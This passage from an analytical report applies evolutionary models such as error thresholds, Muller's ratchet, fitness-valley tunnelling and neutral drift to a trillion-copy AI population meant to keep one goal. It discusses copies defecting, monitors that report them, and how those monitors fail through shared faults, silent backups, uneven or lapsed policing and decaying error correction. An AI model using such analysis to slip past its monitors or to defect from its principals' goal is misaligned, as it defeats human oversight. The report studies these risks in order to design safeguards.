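A goal that survives small changes to the weights would therefore last better under frequent errors than one that depends on precise values. This could favor either the original goal or a defecting one. Random noise made one Mistral model stop refusing harmful requests well before it lost basic knowledge, so in some models a restraint may have the narrower peak. But m is so small in checked digital copying that the outcome depends almost entirely on the heights of the peaks.

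### What viruses show

RNA viruses are the obvious place to look for Eigen's threshold. *The Role of the Flavivirus Replicase in Viral Diversity and Adaptation* gives their error rate as about one in 10,000 per symbol, or roughly one error each time a typical flavivirus copies its 11,000-symbol genome. If every error mattered, the master would have to copy itself about three times as fast as its mutants to survive.

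There is some evidence that such viruses live in a quasispecies balance. Bull and colleagues describe an experiment in which Burch and Chao isolated an unusually fit RNA virus and let it multiply under unchanged conditions. Its fitness fell back to that of the culture it came from, as expected if the isolate was a rare type surrounded by worse mutants. But when Bull and colleagues wrote in 2005, no experiment had demonstrated an error threshold.

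Researchers have also tried to destroy viruses with drugs that make them copy themselves with more errors, a strategy called lethal mutagenesis. *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?* lists reports that such chemicals severely reduced or wiped out populations of eight viruses, including poliovirus and HIV-1.

Researchers disagree about whether this confirms Eigen's theory. *Arenaviruses and Lethal Mutagenesis* treats lethal mutagenesis and "entry into error catastrophe" as two names for the same thing. Wilke disagrees, as do Bull and colleagues. In an error catastrophe, one type that can sustain itself replaces another. A population goes extinct when even its best type leaves fewer than one undamaged successor on average, regardless of how any rival does.

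This argument seems right, and the difference matters for AI copies. If each copy could make 100 others a day, the population would survive until errors ruined 99 percent of the new copies. An error catastrophe could happen at a much lower error rate, and it would leave a thriving population that no longer had its original goal.

The second dispute is about whether the drugs work in practice. *Lethal mutagenesis and evolutionary epidemiology* predicted that viruses would go extinct at around 15 mutations per genome copied, which seemed within reach of drugs that raise mutation rates 10- to 100-fold. But Wang, Zhang and Chang (2026) note in *Rethinking viral evolution* that treatments such as molnupiravir, a drug against COVID-19, often fail to eliminate the virus. In *SARS-CoV-2 Error Catastrophe Under Molnupiravir*, researchers first used two other mutagens to increase the virus's genetic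 diversity. The virus then persisted under molnupiravir but was weakened, and the researchers do not regard this as true resistance.

*In-Host HEV Quasispecies Evolution Shows the Limits of Mutagenic Antiviral Treatments* describes a hepatitis E infection that may be the closest thing to an error catastrophe in these studies. The patient took three courses of ribavirin, which raises the virus's error rate. One master sequence made up 25 to 44 percent of the viruses until day 1,162, and a different one had replaced it by day 1,358. In later samples the most common sequence changed every time and never exceeded about 6 percent, while the virus became insensitive to higher doses. The researchers suggest that viruses in flatter parts of the fitness landscape had an advantage. One infection can't establish this, because the patient's defences and treatment were changing too.

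The drugs may have failed partly because errors are unevenly spread. Arcos and Lauring (2026), in *Mutation rate variability in viral populations*, found that the number of mutations per influenza virus varies more than standard models assume. This raises the extinction threshold, because more viruses end up with few errors. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that some viruses preserve their more accurate lineages by copying them in separate compartments inside the cell.

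Hardware errors are also uneven, since a few faulty chips cause most of them. If errors average M per copy and follow the gamma-Poisson distribution that Arcos and Lauring use, the share of copies without errors is (1 + M/k)^(−k), where a smaller k means more clustering. With k = 0.5 and σ = 2, Eigen's threshold rises from 0.69 to 1.5 errors per copy. So at the same average error rate, a fleet with a few very bad machines preserves the original better than one whose machines are all equally unreliable.

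### Muller's ratchet

A population can also lose its original version when the error rate is below Eigen's threshold. Suppose errors gradually add slightly harmful changes and nothing reverses them. Occasionally, by chance, the last copies with the fewest changes leave no successors without further changes. The best remaining copies then have one more change than before, and the process repeats. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet and each such loss a click.

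Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, describe the standard model. Copies gain an average of U harmful changes per generation, and each change multiplies copying success by 1 − s, so s here is the harm per mutation and not the defectors' advantage. If the number of changes per copy follows a Poisson distribution with mean α, selection reduces the mean to α(1 − s) and errors add U. The two effects balance at α = U/s. A Poisson distribution with that mean gives a share of e^(−U/s) with no changes, so the least-damaged class contains about

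N · e^(−U/s)

copies. Suppose that each of a trillion copies passes on its running state, with one silent error per 100,000 copyings, and that all the errors are inherited and slightly harmful. The results depend heavily on s:

| Harm per error, s | Average errors per copy, U/s | Copies with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 905 billion |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 45 million |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 | 2,000 |
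| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 25 | 14 |

Large errors are less of a problem here than tiny ones, because selection removes their carriers quickly.

Mathematicians still have no exact formula for the speed of the ratchet. Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2026), in *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet*, conclude that clicks become rare when N · s · e^(−U/s) is large. They simulated 1,000 populations of 10,000 individuals with U = 0.04 and s = 0.01, which makes this quantity about 1.8. The ratchet clicked at least once within 2,000 generations in 942 of them. The same quantity is 45 in the second row of the table but only 0.001 in the third, so halving the harm per error could turn a very slow ratchet into a fast one.

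Unlike Eigen's threshold, the ratchet depends on chance, and it disappears in an infinite population. In sexual species, offspring can inherit the undamaged parts of two damaged parental genomes, which is one proposed explanation for why sex evolved.

A simpler remedy for operators of AI copies is to keep the original file and restore it. A click is irreversible only if the undamaged version no longer exists anywhere. With the error rate above, restoring the whole population every 1,000 days would keep the share of copies with any error at or below about 1 percent, even if selection removed none of them. The copies would lose whatever they had learned since the last restoration, unless the operators stored it separately and checked it. Restoration would be less effective above Eigen's threshold, because errors would immediately start displacing the original again.

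### When the machinery decays

Restoring a file doesn't help if the machines that use it have deteriorated. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, uses this idea to explain why nobody has found alien probes in the solar system. A von Neumann probe would fly to another star, mine raw materials there and build more probes, which would fly on. Even slow probes could fill the galaxy in a small fraction of its age.

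In Kowald's model each generation works only 95 percent as well as the one before, so after n generations a probe's performance is

S(n) = 0.95ⁿ

A probe takes 425/(S(n) − 0.1) years to build its successors. This time starts at 500 years and grows without limit as performance, S(n), approaches 10 percent, where copying stops. The probes reach that point after 45 generations, so with stars five light years apart, the expansion stops at 225 light years. The first 100 light years take 29,000 years, including travel at 1 percent of the speed of light, and the next 100 take 114,000.

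These errors can build up in the probe's machinery without changing a single bit in its computer. Kowald's model therefore describes the error catastrophe that the chemist Leslie Orgel proposed in 1963, not Eigen's. Orgel's proposal concerns ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins. Ribosomes themselves contain proteins, so a faulty ribosome may help to build even worse ones, even if the genes are intact.

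Such errors don't always grow. In a simple model, each generation adds new faults amounting to a and passes on b times the faults it inherited. If b is below 1, the faults settle at a/(1 − b). With 1 percent new faults and half of the old ones passed on, they settle at 2 percent. If b is 1 or more, the faults grow until copying fails. According to Kowald, b is normally below 1 in living cells.

In his own formula, any loss per generation, however small, eventually stops the expansion. The limit of 225 light years depends heavily on the 5 percent figure, which he chose for illustration. With a loss of 0.01 percent, the same formula gives a limit of about 115,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way.

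Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes accurate enough to copy themselves indefinitely, but argues that they would have no reason to. Quality checks take time and equipment, so a less accurate probe can copy itself faster. Distant stars are also worth less to the builders, because reports from 200 light years away would take tens of thousands of years to arrive, far longer than he expects any individual to live. Impatient builders would therefore do best with a less accurate design, even though it eventually fails.

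Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies that error-correcting codes and a limit on the number of generations would protect the probes' instructions, and that precise measurement and calibration would protect their machinery. The codes wouldn't help Kowald's probes, which fail even with perfect instructions, and a limit on generations would itself end the expansion. Calibration solves the technical problem as long as each generation checks its tools against a standard that doesn't decay with them, such as the wavelength of a particular kind of light.

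Ellery's partial reply on cost is that later generations of probes are free to the civilisation that built the first. But that doesn't give impatient builders a reason to accept slower copying at the start. The economic argument is still weak, because it has to apply to every civilisation, and a single patient one could fill the galaxy. It applies even less to an institution built to preserve a goal for a trillion years, whose founders would have chosen durability over speed. It could become relevant if later operators cared more about cheap, fast copying than the founders did.

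## What if defection needs several separate changes?

Every calculation so far has assumed that a single change causes defection. Engineers could design the population so that one change is not enough. Suppose each copy has a monitor, a small program that reports the copy for working against the original goal, and each new copy inherits its parent's monitor. A copy that turns against the original goal can then multiply freely only if its monitor has also stopped working.

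If a copy loses only its loyalty, the monitor reports it and policing removes its line. If it loses only its monitor, it keeps working loyally and gains nothing, and it may do worse if other copies check that the monitor still responds. Biologists call this a fitness valley, because a lineage must pass through types that do worse than the original to reach one that does better. If the half-changed types do as well as the original, biologists call the path a plateau.

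Half-changed copies could take over the whole population by luck and gain the second change later, or a small line of them could gain the second change before it dies out. The second route is now called stochastic tunnelling. Komarova, Sengupta and Nowak described such "stochastic tunnels" in *Mutation-selection networks of cancer initiation* (2003). According to *Stochastic Tunneling of Two Mutations in a Population of Cancer Cells* (Haeno, Maruvka and colleagues, 2013), Iwasa, Michor and Nowak derived an explicit rate for tunnelling in 2004, for half-changed cells that are neutral or at a disadvantage. Weissman, Desai and colleagues extended the theory to any number of changes in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (2009). With the figures used below, their formula implies that tunnelling is the more likely route in any population of more than about 200 copies.

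### The rate for K changes

Here u is the chance per copying of each separate change, still one in a billion. Half-changed copies have a disadvantage δ of 10 percent, and a fully changed copy has a chance p of 1 percent that its line survives the risky early generations.

About 10,000 half-changed copies (Nu/δ) exist at any time, the same as the number of single-change defectors under this level of policing. If the second change has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring at each copying, a fully changed copy appears about once every 270 years. Only one in 100 of these starts a lasting line, so a takeover begins about once every 27,000 years.

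Each further change adds the same factor. A half-changed copy's line averages 1/δ copies before it dies out, so it gains the next change with probability u/δ. For K changes in a fixed order, takeovers start at a rate of

N · u · (u/δ)^(K−1) · p

per generation. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) finds the same dependence on population size and mutation rate: the crossing rate is proportional to N times u to the power of the number of steps.

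If the K changes can happen in any order, there are K! possible sequences (K × (K − 1) × … × 1). Weissman and colleagues show that this multiplies the rate by K! when all the types with only some of the changes are at a clear disadvantage.

| Changes needed | Average wait, fixed order | Average wait, any order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 days | 0.1 days |
| 2 | 27,000 years | 14,000 years |
| 3 | 2.7 trillion years | 460 billion years |
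| 4 | 3 × 10²⁰ years | 10¹⁹ years |

If defection needs three changes that can come in any order, the chance of at least one takeover starting within a trillion years is about 89 percent. If it needs four such changes, the chance is about one in 11 million.

The number of safeguards affects the crossing rate far more than the number of copies does. If the changes must happen in a fixed order, one more independent safeguard cuts the rate by a factor of 100 million, while doubling the population only doubles it. Removing partly changed copies faster also helps. Raising their disadvantage from 1 to 10 percent makes crossings 10 times rarer when defection needs two changes and 100 times rarer when it needs three.

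Faster removal can't prevent every takeover, though. Even if policing catches every half-changed copy before it copies itself, both errors can occur in the same copying. If defection needs two changes, a takeover would then start about every 270,000 years.

There may also be many ways to complete a defection. Weissman and colleagues point out that there are far more pairs of mutations than single ones, so a useful pair may arise in a population before a useful single change does. The seven-billion-weight model with 112 billion possible single-bit flips has about 6 × 10²¹ pairs of flips. Engineers could test all the single flips, find no defector, and still know little about the pairs.

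### When the first change costs nothing

The long waits in the table depend on policing removing half-changed copies. To see what happens without this, let h be the chance that a half-changed copy's line eventually produces a successful fully changed one. In the model used by Weissman and colleagues, a half-changed copy dies at rate 1, splits in two at rate 1 − δ and produces a successful fully changed copy at rate up. When h, δ and up are small, these rates give

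h² + δh = up

If δ is large, the first term hardly matters and h = up/δ, as before. If δ is zero, h = √(up). In the running example, setting δ to zero raises h from one in 10 billion to about one in 316,000.

This is because neutral lines occasionally become very large. A neutral line survives for T generations with a probability of roughly 1/T. If it does, it has about T members by then, so it has had roughly T² chances to gain the second change. A line with disadvantage δ almost never grows much beyond 1/δ members.

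It is tempting to conclude that the wait is 1/(Nuh), which is 316 days. This is how often a line that will eventually succeed begins, but such a line takes 600 years on average to gain its second change. The simple formula ignores this delay, and *Tunneling in Spatial Moran Models* gives its range as populations well below 1/u, which is a billion here. A trillion copies produce 1,000 new half-changed lines every day, so what matters is which line finishes first. The number of half-changed copies grows by about 1,000 a day, and the formula that Weissman and colleagues derive for this case gives an average wait of

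√(π / (2N · u · u · p)) ≈ 12,500 generations

where π is the usual 3.14. That is about 34 years, compared with 27,000 when half-changed copies have a 10 percent disadvantage. By then about 12.5 million copies, or one in 80,000, would have no working monitor, and all of them would still be loyal.

A third safeguard adds much less protection on a plateau. If both intermediate stages are neutral, three changes in a fixed order take roughly 2,400 years by a similar calculation, instead of 2.7 trillion. A very small disadvantage adds effectively no protection. With two changes, half-changed copies are effectively neutral if their disadvantage is well below about one in 8,000 per day.

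An untested backup creates this kind of plateau. Suppose each copy has two monitors, and the second takes over silently when the first fails. Losing the first then has no visible effect, so copies with only one working monitor accumulate. Many tumour suppressor genes work like this. A cell has two versions of such a gene. In *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys*, Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues (2009) explain that losing one is neutral if the other can do the job alone. In 1971 Alfred Knudson inferred from the incidence of retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer, that two such losses determine how fast the disease develops. Researchers later identified the gene as RB1.

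For AI copies, the remedy is to test each safeguard separately and remove or repair any copy with a failed safeguard, even if it behaves perfectly.

### Do real populations cross valleys?

The best controlled evidence comes from Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Programs copy themselves faster if they evolve to perform logic operations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an earlier experiment in which some lineages acquired harmful mutations on the way to evolving the most complex of these operations. Two of the mutations halved fitness.

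Such mutations might have been accidents that the lineages later recovered from. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, tested this by preventing harmful mutations altogether. *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010) describes the design of the original experiments. Each treatment had 50 populations of up to 10,000 programs, which evolved for about 45,000 generations. Every program had 50 instructions and a 25 percent chance of a mutation each time it divided. The software tested each mutant before it entered the population, and either undid any harmful mutation or replaced it with another kind.

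The populations that could have harmful mutations ended up significantly fitter. The researchers then traced the ancestry of the most successful program in each population and undid the harmful mutations one at a time. According to Covert, they found only 36 cases across all 50 populations in which a later mutation had turned a harmful one into an advantage, and only 11 of these were necessary for further evolution. But those 11 made a large difference, because without them evolution might have stalled for a very long time.

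Avida's high mutation rate limits what this result implies for AI copies. A half-changed program in Avida had a one in four chance of a further mutation at every division, though usually not the one it needed. In the running example, a half-changed copy and all its descendants together have about a one in 100 million chance of gaining the right change. Covert and colleagues found that substantially raising or lowering the mutation rate reduced or eliminated the long-term benefit of harmful mutations. Their experiment is good evidence that populations can use routes through harmful mutations, but it doesn't show how often a population with accurate copying would.

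In *From Bad to Good*, Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) found the same kind of reversal in simulated RNA molecules. Initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as initially beneficial ones, partly because many became advantageous while spreading. The evidence from living populations is less direct. Weissman and colleagues cite a 2007 influenza study suggesting that one of the virus's surface proteins often acquires useful pairs of changes before useful single ones.

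They also checked their formulas against simulations of defections (in this report's terms) that needed two or three changes, running 500 simulated populations for each set of parameter values. The predictions were close across most of the range, but off by about 30 percent where the population produced roughly one first change per generation.

### One fault that breaks two safeguards

All of these rates assume that each change happens separately. Suppose a fraction f of the errors that break one safeguard also break the other. Takeovers then start at an additional rate of N·u·f·p, which exceeds the tunnelling rate once f is greater than u/δ, or one in 100 million in the running example. With three safeguards, the threshold for errors that break all three is one in 10¹⁶. If one error in a billion broke all three, the average wait would fall from 2.7 trillion years to about 270,000 years.

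Shared code could easily make f larger than this. Two monitors might use the same library to send their reports, so one corrupted block of that library would stop both from reporting. A copy might also carry its goal and its habit of reporting misconduct in the same weights, so damage to one could affect the other.

Cancer treatment has a similar problem. Doctors have combined imatinib and dasatinib to treat chronic myeloid leukaemia, but Haeno and colleagues note that the combination often fails after only one or two genetic changes. Both drugs target the same protein, and these changes all occur in one part of it.

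Even safeguards with nothing in common can fail together if errors cluster. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* combines a mathematical model with tumour data and finds that bursts of mutation substantially speed up adaptation by tunnelling. Hardware errors cluster too. If they all came from one machine in 1,000, roughly the share of defective chips in Google's fleet, a copy made on such a machine would have a one-in-a-million chance of each change. Both changes would then occur in the same copying 1,000 times as often as they would if the same number of errors were spread evenly across machines. A takeover would start about every 270 years.

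Uneven policing has a similar effect. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* found in simulations that lasting differences in copying success between genetically identical individuals help a population cross valleys. For AI copies, such differences could come from the machines they run on. If 1 percent of machines were unpoliced and new copies stayed on the same type of machine as their parents, half-changed copies on the unpoliced machines would be neutral. The average wait would be about 340 years.

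Policing can also vary over time. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) notes that half-changed types can grow for a while even if their average growth rate is negative. If a 1,000-day lapse in policing made half-changed copies neutral, they would reach about a million, as single-change defectors would. The chance that a takeover starts in that time would rise from 0.01 percent to about 0.5 percent.

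The first change may also make the second more likely. In a 2004 model that Haeno and colleagues describe, small growths with genetic instability were much more likely to progress to cancer than stable ones. If losing the monitor also disabled a file check and made the second change 1,000 times as likely, the 27,000-year wait would shrink to 27 years.

Operators could test for shared failures by breaking one safeguard at random many times and counting how often the other fails too. To show with 95 percent confidence that f is below one in 100 million, they would need about 300 million trials without a double failure. That may be feasible for software faults, but testing three safeguards would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ trials. Builders would have to rely mostly on the design instead, for example by running the safeguards on different kinds of chip, with separately written code and separately stored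 files.

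## What happens to the parts of a goal that nothing checks?

Operators can test whether a monitor reports offences by staging one, but they can't stage every situation that a goal covers. For example, a copy's goal affects what it would do if it met an alien civilisation, or if two rival groups both claimed to be its rightful operators. Until such a situation arises, an error that changes what the copy would do in it doesn't affect how many successors the copy leaves, and tests of everyday behaviour don't find it. The error is neutral, so only drift and further errors affect how common it becomes.

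### Neutral and nearly neutral changes

In the 1960s most biologists assumed that natural selection determines which genetic changes spread through a species. Kimura argued in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968) that too many changes spread for this to be true. Comparisons between animals suggested that a protein of 100 amino acids changes about once in 28 million years. Such a protein is encoded by only 300 of the roughly four billion letters in a mammal's genome, so at that rate a change would spread somewhere in the genome about once every two years.

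Haldane had estimated that replacing one variant through selection requires deaths or lost offspring totaling about 30 times a species' population. If a species can survive losing a tenth of its population this way each generation, it can make one replacement per 300 generations. Drift doesn't require these losses, and Kimura concluded that most replacements must be neutral or nearly so. Such replacements happen at the same rate as the errors, whatever the population size.

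In 1973 Tomoko Ohta extended her colleague Kimura's neutral theory to slightly harmful changes. In *Revisiting Ohta 1973* (Sridhar, 2020), she says she knew from Kimura's formula that the chance of takeover varies smoothly around s = 0. Slightly harmful changes therefore behave as neutral if Ne|s| is well below 1, and more of them meet this condition in small populations.

Critics of Ohta's theory objected that it implied genes would steadily deteriorate. Ohta answered that later changes can compensate for earlier ones. For example, some RNA molecules keep their shape because letters on opposite strands pair up, and when an error breaks a pair, a second change can restore it. Selection favours this repair because the organism needs the shape, but nothing favours repairing a detail of a goal that no one checks.

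Genome data have since contradicted Kimura's boldest claim and supported Ohta's. *Half a Century of Controversy* (Galtier, 2024) compares changes that alter a protein with changes that don't. In many groups of organisms, protein-altering changes make up a larger share of the differences between species than of the differences within a species. This suggests that selection spread a substantial fraction of the protein-altering changes that separate species, although estimates of that fraction range from nearly zero to roughly 90 percent. Protein-altering changes are also relatively more common in species with small effective populations, as Ohta's theory predicts.

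The remaining dispute is mostly about the balance between drift and selection. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* describes the nearly neutral theory as extraordinarily successful but notes that this balance is still controversial. Quanta Magazine's *Neutral Theory of Evolution Challenged by Evidence for DNA Selection* (2018) reports that many researchers use neutrality as a default explanation. But failing to rule out neutrality doesn't show that selection is absent, so a detail of a goal that seems not to matter may still be under selection.

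### A thousand unchecked details

Suppose a goal has 1,000 independent details that nothing checks, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of changing at every copying. (These numbers are again illustrations.) A million years at one generation a day is about 3.65 × 10⁸ generations, so we would expect 365 changes along any one copy's line of ancestors. Some details would change more than once, so about 306 of the 1,000 would have changed at least once.

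Some of the repeat changes restore the original answer. If a detail changes with probability c per copying and changes back with probability b, its chance of differing from the original after t generations is

c/(c + b) × (1 − e^(−(c + b)t))

If a question has two possible answers and errors are equally likely in both directions, b equals c. If it has ten equally likely answers, one in nine changes from a wrong answer leads back to the right one, so b is c/9.

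| Time | Total changes | Details changed at least once | Details that differ, two answers | Details that differ, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 365 | 306 | 259 | 300 |
| 1 billion years | 365,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 900 |

The billion-year figures are saturated, which means further errors no longer change the expected number. With two possible answers, half the details still match the original, but only by chance. If errors favoured one answer, that share would change. Galtier describes such a bias in genomes, where a quirk of inheritance makes some letters spread at the expense of others even though they don't help the organism.

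These expected numbers are the same for any population size, but copies agree more in smaller populations. If Ne is a trillion, most copies' ancestral lines have been separate for the whole million years. About 74 percent of copies would still have the original answer to any given two-answer question, so a majority vote would recover all 1,000 details. If Ne is 1,000, all the copies share a recent ancestor and would agree on almost everything, including about 259 wrong answers.

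A large population can also lose this protection. If a copy with any useful change took over, its wrong answers would spread too, because successors inherit the whole file. Even without a takeover, the original answer's share would fall to 50.8 percent after about 5.7 million years. By then, random fluctuations in that share would be about as large as its lead over 50 percent, so the majority would be wrong on roughly one detail in six.

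Rare checks can prevent most of this drift in a large population. Suppose that each copy is asked about one of the 1,000 details, chosen at random, every 1,000 days on average, and that operators remove it if its answer has changed. Each changed detail then has a disadvantage of one in a million per day, and at any time only about one copy in 1,000 has a particular detail wrong. If Ne is only 1,000, though, Ne|s| is 0.001 and the details drift almost as much as they would without checks. Operators who copy from 1,000 sources a day would do better to ask each source all 1,000 questions, which takes a million questions a day instead of the billion needed for random checks.

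Real neural networks probably don't store each detail of a goal independently. If the same weights affect both tested and untested behaviour, testing the first partly protects the second. Biologists call it pleiotropy when one gene affects several traits. In the simulations of *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, traits that organisms express only under certain conditions became less well adapted while those conditions were absent, and this happened faster when the links between traits could also evolve. The protection that shared weights provide might therefore weaken over time.

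### When an unchecked detail starts to matter

A neutral change to a goal can become important under new circumstances. Suppose the copies' goals differ on whether they may use hardware that nobody owns. This difference has no effect while every machine has an owner. But if the owners of a large data centre disappear, copies whose goals allow them to use it can multiply there, while the others do not use it.

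By then many copies may already have the changed answer. After 1,000 years, 365 million of the trillion copies would have it, and after a million years, about 259 billion would. Policing that kept ordinary defectors at 10,000 would have missed all of these copies, because they had done nothing wrong. With a 1 percent advantage, the 259 billion would grow to half the population in about 105 days, while defectors that start from zero with the same advantage would need about four and a half years.

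If Ne is 1,000, the changed answer is more likely to be in nearly all copies or nearly none. There is roughly a 26 percent chance that practically every copy has it when it starts to matter, leaving almost no loyal copies to police the others. A large population is almost certain to contain a dangerous minority, but it keeps a majority that could respond.

### Learning from the previous generation

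So far, each copy has inherited its goal as a file. If each generation instead learns its goal from the previous generation's behaviour, parts of the goal can disappear without any hardware error, because a finite sample of behaviour leaves some of them out.

*Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2010) describes a chain of learners. Each one estimates a model from its teacher's output, then produces output for the next student. In the simplest case, the model is a biased coin. The teacher flips it a fixed number of times, and the share of heads becomes the bias of the student's coin. This is ordinary genetic drift, and it ends when the coin always lands on the same side. In one run with 100 flips per generation, that took 115 generations.

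Crutchfield and Whalen then gave the chain of learners a rule to preserve. In one case, the chain began with strings of zeros and ones in which two zeros never appear in a row. Sampling noise gradually changes how often a zero follows a one. If zeros become too rare, learners lose the rule and infer a coin flip, which eventually produces only ones. If a zero comes to follow every one, the strings alternate forever. Neither outcome has any randomness left, so every later learner infers the same model. Crutchfield and Whalen call this structural stasis, and chains that began with such a rule reached it much faster than chains that began with a coin. Their model leaves out mutation and selection, and the drift would disappear with infinitely large samples.

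Later work on AI models trained on other models' output supports the prediction that rare content disappears first. Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that a model of single-word frequencies, retrained only on its own output, follows the Wright–Fisher process exactly. A rare word can be missing from the next batch just as a lone defector can leave no descendants. If copies learned from a million decisions, a type of situation that arises once in a million decisions would be absent 37 percent of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the error rate assumed for file copying, although the copies might still infer the right response from similar cases.

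In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) tested the prediction with simple models that choose each word from the two before it. The first model learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and twelve generations later the training text had only 20 percent of the original rare words. A neutral drift model with no fitted parameters predicted the losses to within three percentage points throughout. When 10 percent of each generation's text was fresh human writing, 49 percent of the rare words survived.

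The theory fits neural networks less exactly. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), two kinds of network collapsed more slowly than drift predicts because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. This also preserved false variants. Le's lineage of a small pretrained language model kept 59 percent of its rare words after ten generations, compared with the 33 percent that drift predicted. Each generation started from the same pretrained weights, which Le considers the obvious candidate for the source of the extra words.

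None of Le's lineages came close to structural stasis, the final state without variation. The evidence therefore supports the early loss of rare content much better than it supports stasis, which Crutchfield and Whalen themselves considered a poor model of human communication.

Poorly chosen checks can speed up the loss or hide it. When Le kept only the output that a reference model scored as most likely, 2 percent of the rare words survived, compared with 20 percent when he kept a random half. Operators who copied only the most typical-looking AIs might lose rare parts of a goal in the same way. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained an image generator partly on its own output, with added noise. After six rounds, the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original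 share, but a check that counted bags would have missed this because a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags.

### Hanson on digital cultures

The economist Robin Hanson thinks human cultures already have a similar problem. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that norms and status markers now change faster than they did centuries ago, while there are fewer cultures and less selection among them. People who live together tend to share such norms, so selection has to act on whole cultures. When that selection is weak, harmful norms can spread, and he thinks falling fertility is a likely result. Digital minds modeled on humans would also take their norms from a culture, and could have the same problem.

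However, Hanson expects selection among digital minds to be much stronger. Their numbers could grow faster than the economy, which would push wages down to subsistence and expose badly adapted cultures to poverty, disease and war. He expects drift to persist mainly if humans control digital minds so tightly that they can't form cultures of their own, and he counts this as a drawback of AI safety efforts.

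One reader asked whether a virtual world could easily prevent poverty, war and especially disease. If it could, selection would stay weak and Hanson's remedy would fail. Another pointed out that digital minds would have their own reasons to worry about drift. An AI might refuse to build an improved successor if it couldn't make sure the successor shared its goals.

A more basic problem with Hanson's remedy is that selection among cultures favours whichever values help a culture survive and grow, and these need not be the founders' values. In a population built to preserve one goal, the remedy would replace undirected drift with the kind of selection that lets defectors spread. Founders who want to keep their own values need a record of them to compare with the population's current values.

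### Comparing every copy with the original

If operators compare each copy's hash with the original's, they check every bit in the file. A copy whose answer about unowned hardware has changed fails the comparison even if the situation never arises, so the number of wrong answers after a million years falls from 259 to practically zero. Le's experiments found a benefit from keeping originals in a different setting, where the training text kept every rare word when each generation trained on all the earlier text as well as the new.

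Comparing hashes doesn't cover what copies learn after they start running. Two copies with identical weights can apply the goal differently if their memories differ, and those memories can drift if successors inherit them. A copy with a matching hash also keeps the original's responses to situations its builders never considered, including responses they would have rejected.

Even a perfectly preserved goal can become outdated. Le trained models on invented facts, some of which changed between generations. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights remembered more when the facts stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed. Similarly, a goal of obeying a particular government becomes ambiguous if that government splits in two. A fresh copy of the original could decide which half to obey, but it would have to learn about the split from records that later copies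 wrote.

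## Would the error correction itself decay?

Comparing hashes protects a goal only as long as copies keep doing it. The program that compares them is itself a file, so if each copy inherits it from its parent, a copying error can disable it. The descendants of that copy will then change faster than those of other copies.

Cells carry genes for proofreading and repairing DNA, and a mutation that breaks one of them raises the rate of other mutations. Biologists call a lineage with such a mutation a mutator. Mutators often take over large populations, even though far more mutations are harmful than useful.

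### Mutators in Lenski's bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor and grew them on a small daily ration of glucose. Sniegowski, Gerrish and Lenski reported in 1997 that three of the populations had become mutators, with mutation rates about 100 times the original. The change happened at 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500 generations (Sniegowski, 2017). By 50,000 generations, six of the 12 were mutators, and Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, note that these six adapted faster than the other six.

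Bacteria pass on their whole genome, so a broken repair gene, or mutator, spreads along with any useful mutation in the same cell, which biologists call hitchhiking. Most genes hitchhike passively, but *The fixation probability of rare mutators in finite asexual populations* (2008) points out that a mutator improves its own chances of hitchhiking by producing more useful mutations. It also produces more harmful ones, but because a single new mutator would almost certainly disappear anyway, a harmful mutation only slightly lowers its chance of taking over, while a useful one raises it enormously.

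This works only in large populations. *Interference effects of deleterious and beneficial mutations in large asexual populations* (2018) gives the critical size as

N = 1 / (b × P)

where b is the number of useful mutations per harmful one and P is the chance that a useful mutation takes over. If b is one in a million and P is 2 percent, the critical size is 50 million, far below the trillion copies in the running example. Liu and Zhang cite a yeast experiment that fits this pattern, in which a mutator strain overtook the normal one within about 250 generations in large cultures but not in small ones.

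Copying accuracy can also recover. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, describe one of Lenski's populations whose mutation rate rose 150-fold after about 25,000 generations. Within another 10,000 generations, two mutations had each halved it. According to the experiment's website, The LTEE, the rate falls in stages because halving a hundredfold increase halves the damage from harmful mutations and still leaves 50 times the original supply of useful ones.

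Mutation rates can fall again even if the original repair gene stays damaged. In *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli*, researchers spent 1,500 generations growing bacteria that were missing part of a repair gene. They found variants that still had the damaged gene but mutated at less than a thirty-fifth of the earlier rate. For AI copies, though, if error correction recovered late, it would preserve whatever goal the population had by then.

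### How accurate can selection make copying?

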